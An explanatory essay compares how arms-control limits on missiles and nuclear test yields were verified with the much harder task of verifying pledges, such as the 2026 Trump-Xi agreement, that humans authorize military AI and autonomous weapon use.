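# Verifying limits on automation compared with verifying limits on capability

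## What is being limited, and what it means to verify a limit

In arms control, states agree to restrain their own armed forces in return for similar restraint by others. The best-known treaties limit equipment, for example the number of missiles a state may keep or the size of the nuclear devices it may test. In recent years governments have also promised to reserve certain decisions for people. Verification, which means checking whether the other side is keeping its word, developed mainly around equipment, and it is much less clear how anyone would check a promise about decisions. The problem also arises outside nuclear weapons, because some proposals for governing artificial intelligence (AI) would limit what AI systems may do without human approval.

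The latest such promise came out of Shenzhen, in China, where US President Donald Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping met on November 19, 2026. A day later US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. Bessent put the commitment in three different ways, according to the Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Humans should take part in "any military decisions" that the technology makes. The technology should not be autonomous "for major military actions". And no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. (Bessent called the technology "SI", for "super intelligence", a term that the two leaders had agreed on in September, as the White House told CBS News in *Trump and Xi agree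 to set up AI safety channel* (2026).)

Neither government had released a joint statement or treaty text on this agreement, Faisal (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, although the two presidents did join Russia in a written statement on nuclear risk. Trump spoke at a press conference of "some joint guardrails", and the Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi called for AI to stay under human control. Xi had used much the same wording at the September talks, which also dealt with a US-China dialogue on AI, as Stan (2026) reported in *‘Always under human control’*. Trump warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). More than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the agreement would work, as Udinmwen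 (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

What counts as a breach depends on how the limit is worded. If a drone picks out a truck and destroys it with no human approving the shot, that breaks a rule about "any military decisions", but probably not a rule about "major military actions". If a general orders an air campaign and software then chooses each of several thousand targets, a human has launched the operation, which satisfies the last of Bessent's versions. Whether a human took part in the decisions depends on whether choosing each target counts as a separate decision. Breaches would also be hard to detect, because a strike is visible to satellites and victims, but the approval, or the lack of one, happens inside a command post and its software, where foreigners do not normally look.

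### Three kinds of limit

A capability limit restricts what a party possesses or can do. Examples are a ceiling on the number of missiles and a maximum yield, or explosive force, for nuclear tests.

A use limit lets the owner keep a weapon but restricts how the owner may use it. For example, under the 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on preventing incidents at sea, both navies kept their ships and guns but promised, among other things, not to simulate attacks by aiming weapons at each other's passing ships. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, offers this agreement as a possible model for military AI. It argues that states will probably refuse to give up whole technologies that promise an advantage, but might more readily accept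 rules on behavior.

An automation limit restricts which decisions a party lets machines make, whatever equipment it has. The main example is the human-authorization rule, under which a human must authorize each use of a weapon, or each action of some specified kind. Su and colleagues mention a domestic example, a bill that members of the US Congress introduced in 2023 to forbid spending government money on using an autonomous weapons system to launch a nuclear weapon.

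Automation limits resemble use limits in that neither restricts hardware. But a use limit governs an act, such as turning a gun toward another ship, which a sailor on that ship can see, while an automation limit governs how a person or machine decided on the act. Two states could own identical missiles, radars and computers and fire the missiles in identical circumstances, yet one could be following a rule requiring human authorization while the other was breaking it.

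Proposals for AI arms control often mix capability limits with automation limits. In *AI Verification*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Mittelsteadt (2021) distinguishes bans on particular applications, such as lethal autonomous weapons, from rules about which choices a state may leave to AI, for example whether to use force. A ban on owning a certain autonomous drone would be a capability limit, even if its sponsors wanted it only because they worried about automation. A rule that lets armies keep the drone but requires a person to approve each shot would be an automation limit.

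Military writers say a human is "in the loop" when the machine cannot act until the human approves, and "on the loop" when the machine acts by itself while a human watches and can stop it. A gun that tracks an incoming missile and waits for an officer's command has a human in the loop; if it fires unless the officer intervenes, the human is on the loop. In 2012, the US Department of Defense adopted a definition of the first arrangement for weapons that need a human operator to select specific targets and authorize engaging them. That definition, which the Arms Control Association quotes in *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, fits an operator and a target rather well but a head of government less well, because the order to use nuclear weapons comes at the end of a long chain of warnings and advice from other people and machines.

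### What verification has to achieve

In arms control, verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement. (Computer scientists use the same word for checking that a program behaves as it should, which causes some confusion when the agreement is about software.) States have three basic terms for the job:

- National technical means are a state's own satellites, seismometers and other sensors, with which it watches others from a distance. They need no access to the other side's territory.
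- On-site inspection is a visit by foreign or international inspectors to a place where a state keeps or makes limited items. It does need access, and governments bargain hard over it. In early 1963, as Daley (2026) recounts in *Proving the Negative*, a single number summed up the distance between the US and Soviet positions on a complete ban on nuclear tests. The number was how many inspections each country would admit in a year.
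- Breakout time is how long a party needs to go from compliance to a violation that matters.

No system of checks catches everything, and Mittelsteadt advises assuming that a state with enough will and money can find some way to cheat. Mittelsteadt adopts a standard for effective verification from Paul Nitze, a former US deputy secretary of defense. By this standard, verification is effective if a party can detect a militarily significant violation of a treaty's limits soon enough to respond and "deny the other side the benefit of the violation".

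Nitze's standard contains a comparison of times. Call the time needed to detect a violation *D*, the time needed to respond *R*, and the breakout time *B*, all counted from the violator's first forbidden step. The standard then requires roughly that

*D* + *R* < *B*

Suppose a state would need twelve months to build enough extra missiles to change the military balance. Its rival would notice after three months and need six more to build an offsetting force. That leaves three months to spare, so the treaty meets the standard even though the first few illegal missiles went undetected. The standard applies only to "militarily significant" violations, so inspectors can miss one hidden missile among a thousand because it changes little.

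Neither advantage carries over easily to a human-authorization rule. If a state already owns the sensors, the missiles and the links between them, *B* may be only as long as it takes to change a software setting. If the rule covers nuclear weapons, a single violation could be militarily significant, so inspectors cannot safely miss any.

Checks that fall short of Nitze's standard can still be useful. Mittelsteadt says a second aim of verification is to discourage cheating, since a government that cannot tell how likely it is to get caught may decide not to cheat. This works only if there is some chance of discovery and the parties know what they have forbidden.

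### What the nuclear powers have promised

The most developed automation limits concern nuclear weapons. All five states that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognizes as nuclear powers have affirmed some form of human control, and India and Pakistan have made similar statements. The Arms Control Association collected these statements in July 2026, before the Shenzhen meeting, and found a "broad but loose consensus".

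Following a nuclear decision through its steps shows how loose the pledges' wording is. Sensors pick up something, analysts judge whether it is an attack, advisers draw up options, a leader decides, officers pass on the order, and crews carry it out. The table shows whether the literal wording of each pledge covers two departures from human control, at opposite ends of this chain. In the first, software alone concludes that an attack is under way and reports this to the leader as fact. In the second, the leader gives the order and software does everything after that, including the launch.

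| Pledge | Operative words | Software alone judges the warning | Software alone carries out the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, UK and France, August 2022 | "informing and executing sovereign decisions" | Covered | Covered |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Not covered | Not covered |
| US Congress, section 1638 of the defense act for 2025 | "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | Not covered | Covered |
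| India, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons" | Unclear | Unclear |
| US, May 2026 | "informing and executing the President's decisions" | Covered | Covered |
| Russia, 2026 | human judgment has "a decisive role" | Unclear | Unclear |

The oldest and widest of these commitments is in a working paper for the 2022 NPT Review Conference, a periodic meeting of the treaty's members. In it, the United States, Britain and France committed themselves to human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and executing a decision on nuclear use. This covers the warning and advice that inform the decision as well as the launch that carries it out. France referred to this commitment in its national report for the 2026 conference. Pakistan and the three Western powers also endorsed the final document of a 2024 summit on military AI in South Korea, which contains nearly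 identical language.

The statement Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on in November 2024 is much narrower. It affirms human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons but does not mention the steps before or after that decision. A president who decided within minutes, based on an assessment no human had examined, would still comply with it. In section 1638, Congress covered a later part of the chain, since "execution" begins once the president has decided.

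Even a single government's wording can change. In its Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, the Biden administration promised a human in the loop for "all actions critical to" informing and executing the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The Trump administration reaffirmed the policy "in all cases" in May 2026, but left out the phrase about all critical actions. The omission may not have been meant to change the policy, but on a strict reading, the newer text no longer requires a human at every critical step.

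The remaining statements are less clear about which steps they cover. Indian Foreign Secretary Vikram Misri told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that decisions regarding nuclear weapons would remain under human control, which may or may not cover decisions about targeting or alert levels. Russia, in its report for the 2026 conference, promised human involvement and judgment with "strict oversight" by the highest leadership, but named no specific step. China, in a white paper of November 2025, wrote of humans taking "ultimate responsibility", but a person can bear responsibility for a launch without having approved it. Su and colleagues found no clear official position from Israel or North Korea, the other two nuclear-armed states, as of October 2025.

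These documents are policy statements, working papers, national reports and a summary of a conversation. Section 1638 is an act of Congress, but it states only U.S. policy. None of them gives another state a right to check anything.

### Terms without definitions

The governments also haven't agreed on what their words mean. The Arms Control Association found no agreed definitions or guidelines for AI in nuclear operations, and no active talks among the major nuclear powers on how to put the principle into practice or enforce it. Su and colleagues observe that no state has fully spelled out which actions count as "critical to informing and executing" a nuclear decision. The United States and China could also both promise human control over "nuclear command, control and communications" and have different equipment in mind. American officials use the term for a set of infrastructures that runs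 from situational awareness to the management of forces, while in China, Su and colleagues write, it refers mainly to software and applications for technical command systems.

In a comment to the United Nations in December 2024, Russia called human control over weapons with AI "an important constraint", but opposed putting "meaningful human control" or phrases such as "forms and degree of human involvement" into international agreements. It objected that these terms have no clear definition in international law. Pakistan, by contrast, supports meaningful human control over nuclear use and urges every nuclear-armed state to endorse it.

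The Russian complaint is partly fair. Inspectors cannot report a breach of a term that the parties never defined, and the parties can dispute what "meaningful" means in every hard case. But Russia has also called discussion of governance frameworks premature because states lack a common understanding. States are unlikely to reach one without such discussion. Su and colleagues report that some observers think Russia takes this position to keep a strategic advantage.

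Resistance has also come from states without nuclear weapons. The United States discussed including a sentence on human control of nuclear use in its 2023 Political Declaration on military AI, but dropped it while seeking other countries' support. In closed meetings, officials from non-nuclear states had worried that a promise to leave nuclear use to humans might make a human decision to use nuclear weapons look legitimate.

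For conventional weapons, which Bessent's account of Shenzhen appears to include, the American rule is looser. A 2023 Pentagon directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each target. If "involved" means that a commander exercised judgment before sending out a weapon that then picks its own targets, the United States may have agreed in Shenzhen to little beyond its current policy. If it means that a person approves each attack, Trump accepted a much stricter rule than the Pentagon's.

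## How limits on missiles and nuclear yields were checked

A limit on the number of missiles leaves much less room for argument than one that depends on the word "involved", and outsiders can check it. Intercontinental missiles are large and slow to build, and each side has only hundreds of them. They depend on factories, silos, submarine ports and garrisons for the trucks that carry mobile missiles, all of which a rival can find and photograph by satellite. But satellites cannot show how many warheads sit under a missile's nose cone, and they may lose track of a truck once it drives into a forest, so negotiators added declarations and visits.

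### Counting missiles under New START

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, was in force from February 2011 to February 2026. It set three ceilings for each side:

- 700 deployed long-range missiles (on land and on submarines) and heavy bombers
- 1,550 warheads on those missiles and bombers, with each bomber counting as one warhead
- 800 missile launchers and heavy bombers in total, deployed or not

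According to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2018), each government began by declaring the numbers, types and locations of its treaty-limited items in a shared database, and had to notify the other of changes. Every missile and bomber carried its own identifying number. The parties also declared how many warheads sat on each deployed missile, which the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes as a first for an arms control treaty.

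Under New START, Russia had to tell the United States 48 hours before a new mobile missile left the factory at Votkinsk, which gave American satellites time to look for it, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* explains. The missile was subject to the treaty as soon as it left, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, but it counted toward the ceiling of 700 only once Russia deployed it. It then went to a declared base, where visiting inspectors could compare its number with the database. A single sighting of a missile that matched no entry would be evidence of a violation.

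Inspectors only had to check enough entries, without the host knowing which ones in advance, to make a false declaration risky, so they did not need to count the whole force. New START allowed each side 18 inspections a year, ten at sites with deployed weapons and eight at sites with only non-deployed ones, according to the U.S. Department of State. Both countries used all 18 in 2011, and by some point in 2012 they had exchanged more than 2,300 notifications, the department reported in its *New START Treaty Implementation Update*.

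These checks depended on both governments' continued consent. The two governments paused inspections in 2020 because of COVID-19 and never resumed them. The Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* recounts that on February 28, 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia formally notified the United States that it was suspending inspections and data exchanges. The United States responded by withholding its own data and notifications. For New START's last three years, each side had to rely mainly on its satellites and other intelligence.

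In September 2025 Russia offered to observe the New START ceilings for one more year, without verification, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. The United States had not formally replied when the treaty expired on February 5, 2026, according to Liang's (2026) *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*. Six days later, Russian Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov said Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did. In Shenzhen in November, the American, Chinese and Russian leaders promised to talk about reducing nuclear risks but did not restore any ceiling, according to Hilotin's (2026) *'No winners in nuclear war'*.

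### Telling a banned missile from a permitted one

Inspectors can verify a limit by counting missiles only if they can tell one type from another. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. The treaty covered the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which could fly 10,500 kilometers. Both missiles traveled on trucks in sealed canisters, and their stages looked alike from outside. The Votkinsk plant made both, and according to The Moscow Times (2012), the United States feared that the slightly larger SS-25 could conceal an SS-20. The Soviet Union also planned to turn some SS-20 bases into SS-25 bases.

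An SS-20 missile carried three nuclear warheads and an SS-25 carried one. Warheads give off fast neutrons, and three produce a different pattern from one. American negotiators chose to rely on this difference because inspectors could measure it through a closed canister, and the Soviet Union agreed to the measurements.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*, a chapter from a history of the American inspections, describes the procedure. In the summer of 1989, a US team took readings at two Soviet bases, one with each type of missile. Their Soviet escorts confirmed the readings, which became the benchmark. At a converted base, inspectors then measured the outside of each canister. The missile passed if the result was within 50 percent of the benchmark; otherwise, the Soviet side had to open the canister. Inspectors could also choose one canister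 at random to be opened, whatever the readings were.

The random choice covered a gap in the neutron test, which detects warheads rather than missiles, so an SS-20 refitted with a single warhead might have passed. If one of nine canisters at a base held such a missile, opening one canister at random would expose it one time in nine. But if the Soviet Union had tried this at every base, twenty visits would have given inspectors about a 90 percent chance of finding at least one.

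The hosts gave up little in return, since at most ten inspectors worked outside the canisters for no more than 24 hours, while Soviet escorts watched and recorded the same data. Between June 1988 and June 1991, both countries used their full quotas of 60 short-notice inspections, though most of these did not involve neutron measurements.

### Measuring a 150-kiloton limit

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from testing nuclear weapons underground with yields above 150 kilotons, the energy of 150,000 tons of TNT. Neither country ratified it until 1990, but both said they were observing it from 1976. No inspector could photograph a weapon's yield, and at first the United States had to estimate Soviet yields using seismometers outside the Soviet Union.

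The calculation has two steps. Seismologists first measure the fast waves that travel through the body of the Earth, called P waves, and turn their size into a magnitude, *m*b:

*m*b = log₁₀(*A*/*T*) + *C*

Here *A* is the largest wave amplitude, *T* is the length of one wave cycle in seconds, and *C* corrects for distance. They average the result over many stations. They then convert magnitude to yield with a formula fitted to explosions whose yields they know. For large explosions at the US test site in Nevada, Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, gave this relation, with the yield *Y* in kilotons:

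log₁₀ *Y* = 1.25 *m*b − 4.95

The logarithm of 150 is about 2.18, so a Nevada test exactly at the limit should have a magnitude of (2.18 + 4.95) / 1.25, or about 5.70.

The same explosion produces a higher magnitude at Semipalatinsk, the main Soviet test site, in what is now Kazakhstan. The rock deep under Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs much of the P waves' energy, while the old, cold rock under Kazakhstan transmits it well. Evernden and Marsh put the difference at 0.45 magnitude units, so a Soviet test at the limit should register about 6.15. Because the magnitude scale is logarithmic, putting 6.15 into the Nevada formula gives about 550 kilotons, more than three and a half times the true yield.

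American officials had reason to expect the Nevada formula to overestimate Soviet yields. In 1965 the United States exploded an 80-kiloton device called Longshot in Alaska, where the rock, like that at the Soviet test site, transmits seismic waves well. The formula gave 300 kilotons, as van der Vink and Paine (1993) recount in *The Politics of Verification*. In 1977 a government review panel accepted that Soviet readings needed a correction, but chose one about half as large as the data suggested, to avoid underestimating Soviet tests. Evernden and Marsh give the official correction as 0.2 magnitude units. With that correction, a legal 150-kiloton test would still have been estimated at about 310 kilotons.

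The largest Soviet tests in the years after 1976 had magnitudes of about 6.2. The table shows four ways to convert that magnitude to a yield. The last row uses the relation *m*b = 4.483 + 0.787 log₁₀ *Y*, from Sykes (1991), *Yields of Underground Nuclear Explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR*. This relation is for Shagan River, the part of Semipalatinsk where the Soviet Union held its largest tests in this period.

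| How a magnitude of 6.2 is converted | Resulting yield |
|---|---|
| Nevada formula, no correction | 631 kilotons |
| Nevada formula after subtracting 0.2 | 355 kilotons |
| Nevada formula after subtracting 0.45 | 173 kilotons |
| Sykes's relation for Shagan River | 152 kilotons |

These are not official estimates, because the US government's own constants were classified. But they show how the same seismic record could support either a charge of gross cheating or a finding of compliance. People who believed the Soviet Union was cheating claimed yields of 260 to 800 kilotons, according to the University of Alaska Geophysical Institute's *Nuclear Test Detection*. In March 1987 the Reagan administration told Congress that a number of Soviet tests constituted a "likely violation".

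Critics of the treaty distrusted the correction. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* argued that the Carter administration had introduced it to avoid confronting Moscow, and that it made tests of around 300 kilotons legal on paper. But Rayleigh waves, which travel along the Earth's surface and largely bypass the hot rock under Nevada, provided independent evidence for the correction. When Evernden and Marsh compared yields estimated from Rayleigh waves and P-waves for 33 Soviet tests, the uncorrected P-wave estimates were three to four times as high. A correction of 0.45 brought the two sets of estimates into good agreement at Semipalatinsk.

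The accusers also argued that the largest explosions at Semipalatinsk grew markedly about two years after the treaty was signed, so if the Soviet Union had tested up to the limit at first, it must have exceeded it later. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for Congress, pointed out that the Soviet Union might have moved its bigger tests there from its Arctic site. When analysts used a low correction, about ten of more than 200 Soviet tests had best estimates above the 150-kiloton limit, but so did roughly as many American tests under the same method. Some estimates above the limit are to be expected, because if a country tests exactly at the limit, about half the measurements will come out slightly high.

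Officials also misdescribed this random error. They said American estimates were accurate to a factor of two, which means that 95 percent of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Defense Department witnesses told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore have been 300. As van der Vink and Paine note, a 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of being measured as within the legal limit, and the same chance of being measured at 600 kilotons or more. A country that cheated could not control whether the measurement would be too high or too low. Analysts could also reduce the error by combining independent methods. With three methods, each accurate to a factor of two, the combined factor is 2 to the power 1/√3, or about 1.5.

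President Reagan preferred CORRTEX, a method in which foreign technicians lower a cable into a hole about ten meters from the device and time how fast the shock wave crushes the cable. In 1988 each country measured an explosion at the other's test site. The *Washington Post* reported that CORRTEX measured the American explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, which was over the limit. According to the Soviet news agency TASS, distant seismometers, which were supposed to be unreliable, measured it at 140. The treaty entered into force in December 1990 with a protocol that provided for both methods.

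Sykes's later estimates support Soviet compliance, but they were not accurate enough to rule out a violation of 10 percent or less. He put five tests between 1976 and mid-1988 at 157 to 170 kilotons, close enough to the 150-kiloton limit to be consistent with the treaty. A test of about 193 kilotons, like one the Soviet Union conducted in 1973, before the treaty, would have stood out clearly.

### What made these limits checkable

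Each limit covered something that produced a physical signal its owner could not easily suppress. Missiles and silos reflect light, warheads emit neutrons, and a large explosion shakes the ground thousands of kilometers away. Inspectors could read these signals without knowing anyone's orders or intentions.

The parties had also agreed on a unit, whether a deployed missile, a warhead or a kiloton, and on how to treat borderline results. INF inspectors had the 50 percent rule, and the test-ban negotiators allowed for one or two slight, unintended breaches a year because designers cannot predict a yield exactly. The yield dispute shows that parties also need an agreed way to convert the signal into the unit. Everyone accepted what a kiloton was, and they mostly disagreed about a correction of a few tenths of a magnitude. Data from explosions of known yield at the Soviet site would have settled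 much of the dispute years earlier. The treaty's original protocol called for exchanging such data, but only after ratification.

The third common feature was time: by Nitze's standard, detection and response together must take less time than breakout. Under New START, inspectors could visit about every three weeks, while a state would need far longer to build enough extra missiles and launchers to matter. Nuclear tests can be detected in minutes, but a single reading may be wrong. The Nixon and Ford administrations accepted this because one illegal test would bring little military advantage and a series would reveal the violation. If each 300-kiloton test has a 1 in 40 chance of looking legal, the chance that two tests both look legal is 1 in 1,600, assuming the errors are independent.

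### Where the checks fell short

Mobile missiles were a hard case for this system. Under the 1991 START I treaty, American monitors stationed at the gates of the Votkinsk plant watched what came out. The George W. Bush administration agreed to end this monitoring, and Russia refused to restore it under New START, so New START relied on the 48-hour notices. The Union of Concerned Scientists judged that the notices, together with identifying numbers and base inspections, would still reveal any militarily significant breach. That judgment no longer applied after Russia suspended inspections and data exchanges in 2023.

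The success with nuclear tests also depended on where negotiators set the threshold. A state can muffle a small explosion by detonating it in a large underground cavity. Sykes calculated that, in the parts of the Soviet Union that transmit seismic waves well, a one-kiloton explosion packed tightly in salt has a magnitude of 4.46, while a ten-kiloton explosion in a big enough cavity has a magnitude of only 3.40. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment found that virtually all experts thought a 10-kiloton limit could be monitored well, even against a state determined to cheat. It found no convincing evidence that seismologists could reliably tell muffled tests below one or two kilotons from small earthquakes and industrial blasts.

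Stored warheads were a larger gap, because New START counted warheads on deployed missiles but set no limit on those in storage. It also left out shorter-range "tactical" weapons, of which Russia has more than the United States. A warhead is small enough to keep in a bunker, where satellites cannot count it, and crews can load spare warheads onto existing missiles much faster than a factory can build new missiles. The day after the treaty expired, Thomas DiNanno, the senior US arms control official, said that the United States retained "non-deployed nuclear capacity" that it could use if the president ordered it. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, warned senators that Russia could pull ahead in a race to load more warheads. Liang's report includes both statements.

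Checking that a bunker holds no nuclear warheads is easier than counting the warheads in a full one, because inspectors who measure a real warhead closely enough to authenticate it may also learn how it is built. Researchers have therefore tried checking for the absence of warheads as one partial remedy. The *Menzingen Verification Experiment* (2023), a trial inspection organized by UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, assumed an agreement to remove all nuclear weapons from storage sites near bases with nuclear-capable missiles or aircraft. Participants used radiation measurements to confirm that objects at the site were not nuclear.

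## Why outsiders cannot see whether a human authorizes each use

A radiation detector can help show that a crate holds no warhead, but a control system with a hidden option to fire by itself gives off no comparable signal. What outsiders could check instead depends on where a human-authorization rule takes effect. A remotely controlled armed drone has four such places:

- Control software: the drone's program holds fire until it receives a command from the operator's console.
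- Physical interlocks: the console needs a key, or the weapon needs a code, before it can fire.
- Crew procedure: the people at the console follow set steps for checking a target and confirming an order.
- Doctrine: standing orders lay down who may approve which attacks, and whether that person may hand the authority to someone else in advance.

| Where the rule takes effect | What a satellite could show | What an inspector could learn | What a spy could learn |
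|---|---|---|---|
| Control software | Nothing | What the code does on the day of the visit, if the host opens it | Whether programmers have built an automatic mode |
| Physical interlocks | Nothing | That the weapon needs a key or code | Who holds the codes, and whether a computer can also supply them |
| Crew procedure | At most, whether people come and go | How the crew performs a drill for visitors | What the crew does when no visitors are there |
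| Doctrine | Nothing | Whatever documents the host shows | The real standing orders |

Satellites are poor at showing whether a human authorizes each use because a "smart" missile may look the same as a "dumb" one, as Scharre and Lamberth (2022) point out in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*. An observer may be able to see a vehicle's sensors but not its algorithm. Inspectors get closer, but Lin writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that nobody can tell what a computer is doing without viewing the code actually running on it, and that a determined state could fairly easily disguise the code's purpose.

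Interlocks seem more promising because they are physical. In normal peacetime operation, Soviet missile systems could not carry out a launch order until the leadership had sent a "preliminary command" (Podvig 2025, *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*). But a lock shows only that someone or something must supply the code. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair 1993) reports that the American and Russian militaries each held all the codes needed to order an all-out attack, though many people believed they had to get essential codes from their presidents first. Inspectors could have examined every lock without learning who held the codes.

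Espionage has the best chance of revealing whether a human authorizes each use, because that depends on orders and people's habits. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, suggests that states might intercept orders to use autonomous weapons, or discussions of plans to use them. But a government often cannot publish such evidence without exposing its source, and the other side can change its orders afterward.

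### Perimeter

The Soviet Perimeter system, also called Dead Hand, shows how little outsiders may learn even over decades. It was designed to let Soviet missiles retaliate after a nuclear attack had killed the country's leaders. The General Staff would activate the system in a crisis. If a command post then registered nuclear explosions and lost contact with the General Staff, it could launch rockets that carried radio transmitters. As they flew over the missile fields, these rockets would send launch orders to the missiles, bypassing the local crews.

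The Soviet military tested this arrangement on November 13, 1984. A station near Moscow sent an order to a communications rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket flew within range of missile silos in Kazakhstan and relayed the order to one missile, which launched and flew toward a target area on the Kamchatka peninsula. American intelligence tracked both launches, 40 minutes apart, but they looked like an ordinary test.

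Blair, a former US launch-control officer, reconstructed the test from interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system. He described it in the *New York Times* in October 1993, almost nine years after the test. The Independent reported that other specialists thought his account unlikely but by no means impossible. In 2009, former senior officials at the White House and State Department still said they had never heard of Perimeter, according to a *Wired* article that Infowarrior reposted as *Soviet Doomsday Machine*.

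Knowledgeable people also disagree about whether a human would have made the final decision. General Varfolomei Korobushin, who had been responsible for the Soviet missile forces' control systems, said in December 1992 that light, radioactivity and pressure would trigger the launch, with "no need for anyone to push a button". He added that the system was switched off and would be activated only in a crisis. His account appears in Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995), *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, a study for the US Defense Department. Blair described a small team that carried out certain mechanical steps while the rest ran automatically. A newspaper column about Valery Yarynich, a colonel who worked on Perimeter, described the system as "partially automatic" (West Hawaii Today, 2012).

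Podvig reads the evidence differently. Soviet documents show that officials discussed a fully automatic mode in the 1980s, but that the idea lacked the leadership's support and the system never operated that way. Someone in the chain of command would still have had to assess the situation before launching. It is unknown how much freedom the officers at the reserve command post would have had. Podvig's reading seems better supported because it draws on documents from the time, while Korobushin's account survives only as a summary based on an interviewer's notes.

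Perimeter was compatible with a human-authorization rule if, as Podvig says, an officer would have decided whether to launch. Korobushin says a human would only have switched the system on, and sensors would then have triggered the launch. The bunker, antennas and rockets could be identical in both cases. According to Podvig, one Soviet idea was to warn the adversary when the automatic mode was on, to discourage an attack on the leadership. The United States would have had as much trouble checking that announcement as checking a denial.

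### Why inspection before use proves so little

The case against verifying a human-authorization rule in advance has four premises:

1. The same weapon can operate with or without a human.
2. The difference can be a software setting.
3. A state can change the setting back after an inspector leaves.
4. A human who presses a button may not be exercising control.

If the first three hold, an inspection cannot prove that a weapon will wait for a human the next time it is used. If the fourth also holds, even proof that a human pressed the button would not show that the human made the decision.

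Around 40 countries own armed drones, according to *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024). Altmann notes that the same drone could attack under remote control or by itself, and that the only difference would be whether its software requires a human command.

One objection is that remotely controlled and autonomous versions of a weapon may behave differently in combat even if they look alike. Remote control adds seconds of communication delay and perhaps minutes of human thought, while an autonomous weapon could react in a fraction of a second. Altmann therefore suggests treating implausibly fast reactions as a sign of a breach. Another sign would be a swarm that splits into more independent groups than its operators could steer. If observers count 60 groups and the attacker has only ten operators, each operator would have to steer six at once.

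Reaction speed and swarm size offer some evidence of whether drones are autonomous. An army could hide its drones' autonomy by making them wait several seconds before firing. It would then lose much of the speed that made autonomy attractive, but the drones could still fight when the enemy jammed their radio links. Swarm size can also mislead observers. Kallenborn points out that drones following preprogrammed GPS routes can look much like a coordinated swarm, and arms controllers have shown little concern about such routes.

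Such clues also appear only after an attack, and even then they may not show whether a human authorized it. In March 2021 a United Nations report alleged that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating soldiers in Libya. Ismail Demir, the head of Turkey's defense procurement agency, denied that anyone had used the drone this way, but acknowledged that Turkish systems could field the technology. Knowing what Turkish drones could do therefore did not resolve the dispute over what happened in Libya.

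Some permitted drones may already be able to find, track, identify and prioritize targets, then wait for a "go" signal. Gubrud and Altmann (2013) write in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* that making such a drone fully autonomous "could be as simple as throwing a (software) switch". Other remotely controlled drones might need only new software if they have good sensors and general-purpose computers.

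Gubrud and Altmann also raise the best objection. An army that wants powerful autonomous weapons will probably have to test them extensively in autonomous mode, and it would have trouble hiding a large test program. Without those tests, a cheater could still switch a weapon to autonomous mode, but this would be of little use because nobody would know how the weapon would behave.

But an army could openly test almost everything except the last step, because a drone that waits for a "go" signal also has to find and track targets. Gubrud and Altmann would also exempt some defenses against incoming missiles and shells, so armies could legally gain experience with automatic firing. Outsiders would also have to recognize a forbidden test, which American intelligence failed to do in 1984. The objection is strongest for new kinds of drone swarm, which would need many trials, and weaker for a system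 like Perimeter, which the Soviet Union could exercise with two missile flights that looked routine.

Even if an army accepted the risk to its secrets and let inspectors read its control software, it could upload a different version soon after they left, as Altmann notes. Scharre and Lamberth add that a state could update many systems at once, far more easily than it could build missiles.

Nitze's standard shows how much this matters. Suppose inspectors visit once a month and an illegal missile takes twelve months to build. If they always notice the work on their next visit, their government has at least eleven months to respond. Even poor inspections would be useful. If each visit has only a 20 percent chance of revealing the work, the chance of discovering it within six visits is 1 − 0.8⁶, or about 74 percent, which would still leave about six months to respond.

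Suppose the violation is a setting that takes ten minutes to change. The next inspection may be a month away, more than 4,000 times the breakout time. Even checks every ten minutes would leave no time for a response. The cheater could also restore the legal setting before every announced visit.

Surprise visits would help only a little, because an army can switch the forbidden setting off again, while an illegal missile is still there to be found the next day. If an army turns on the setting for one hour in a 30-day month, a single check at a random moment has a 1 in 720 chance of catching it. Ten years of monthly checks would have about a 15 percent chance of catching it at least once.

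The comparison assumes that the automatic mode is ready to use. If an agreement also banned developing and testing that mode, breakout would start with the first forbidden test and might take months. That would help only with states that have never built such a mode.

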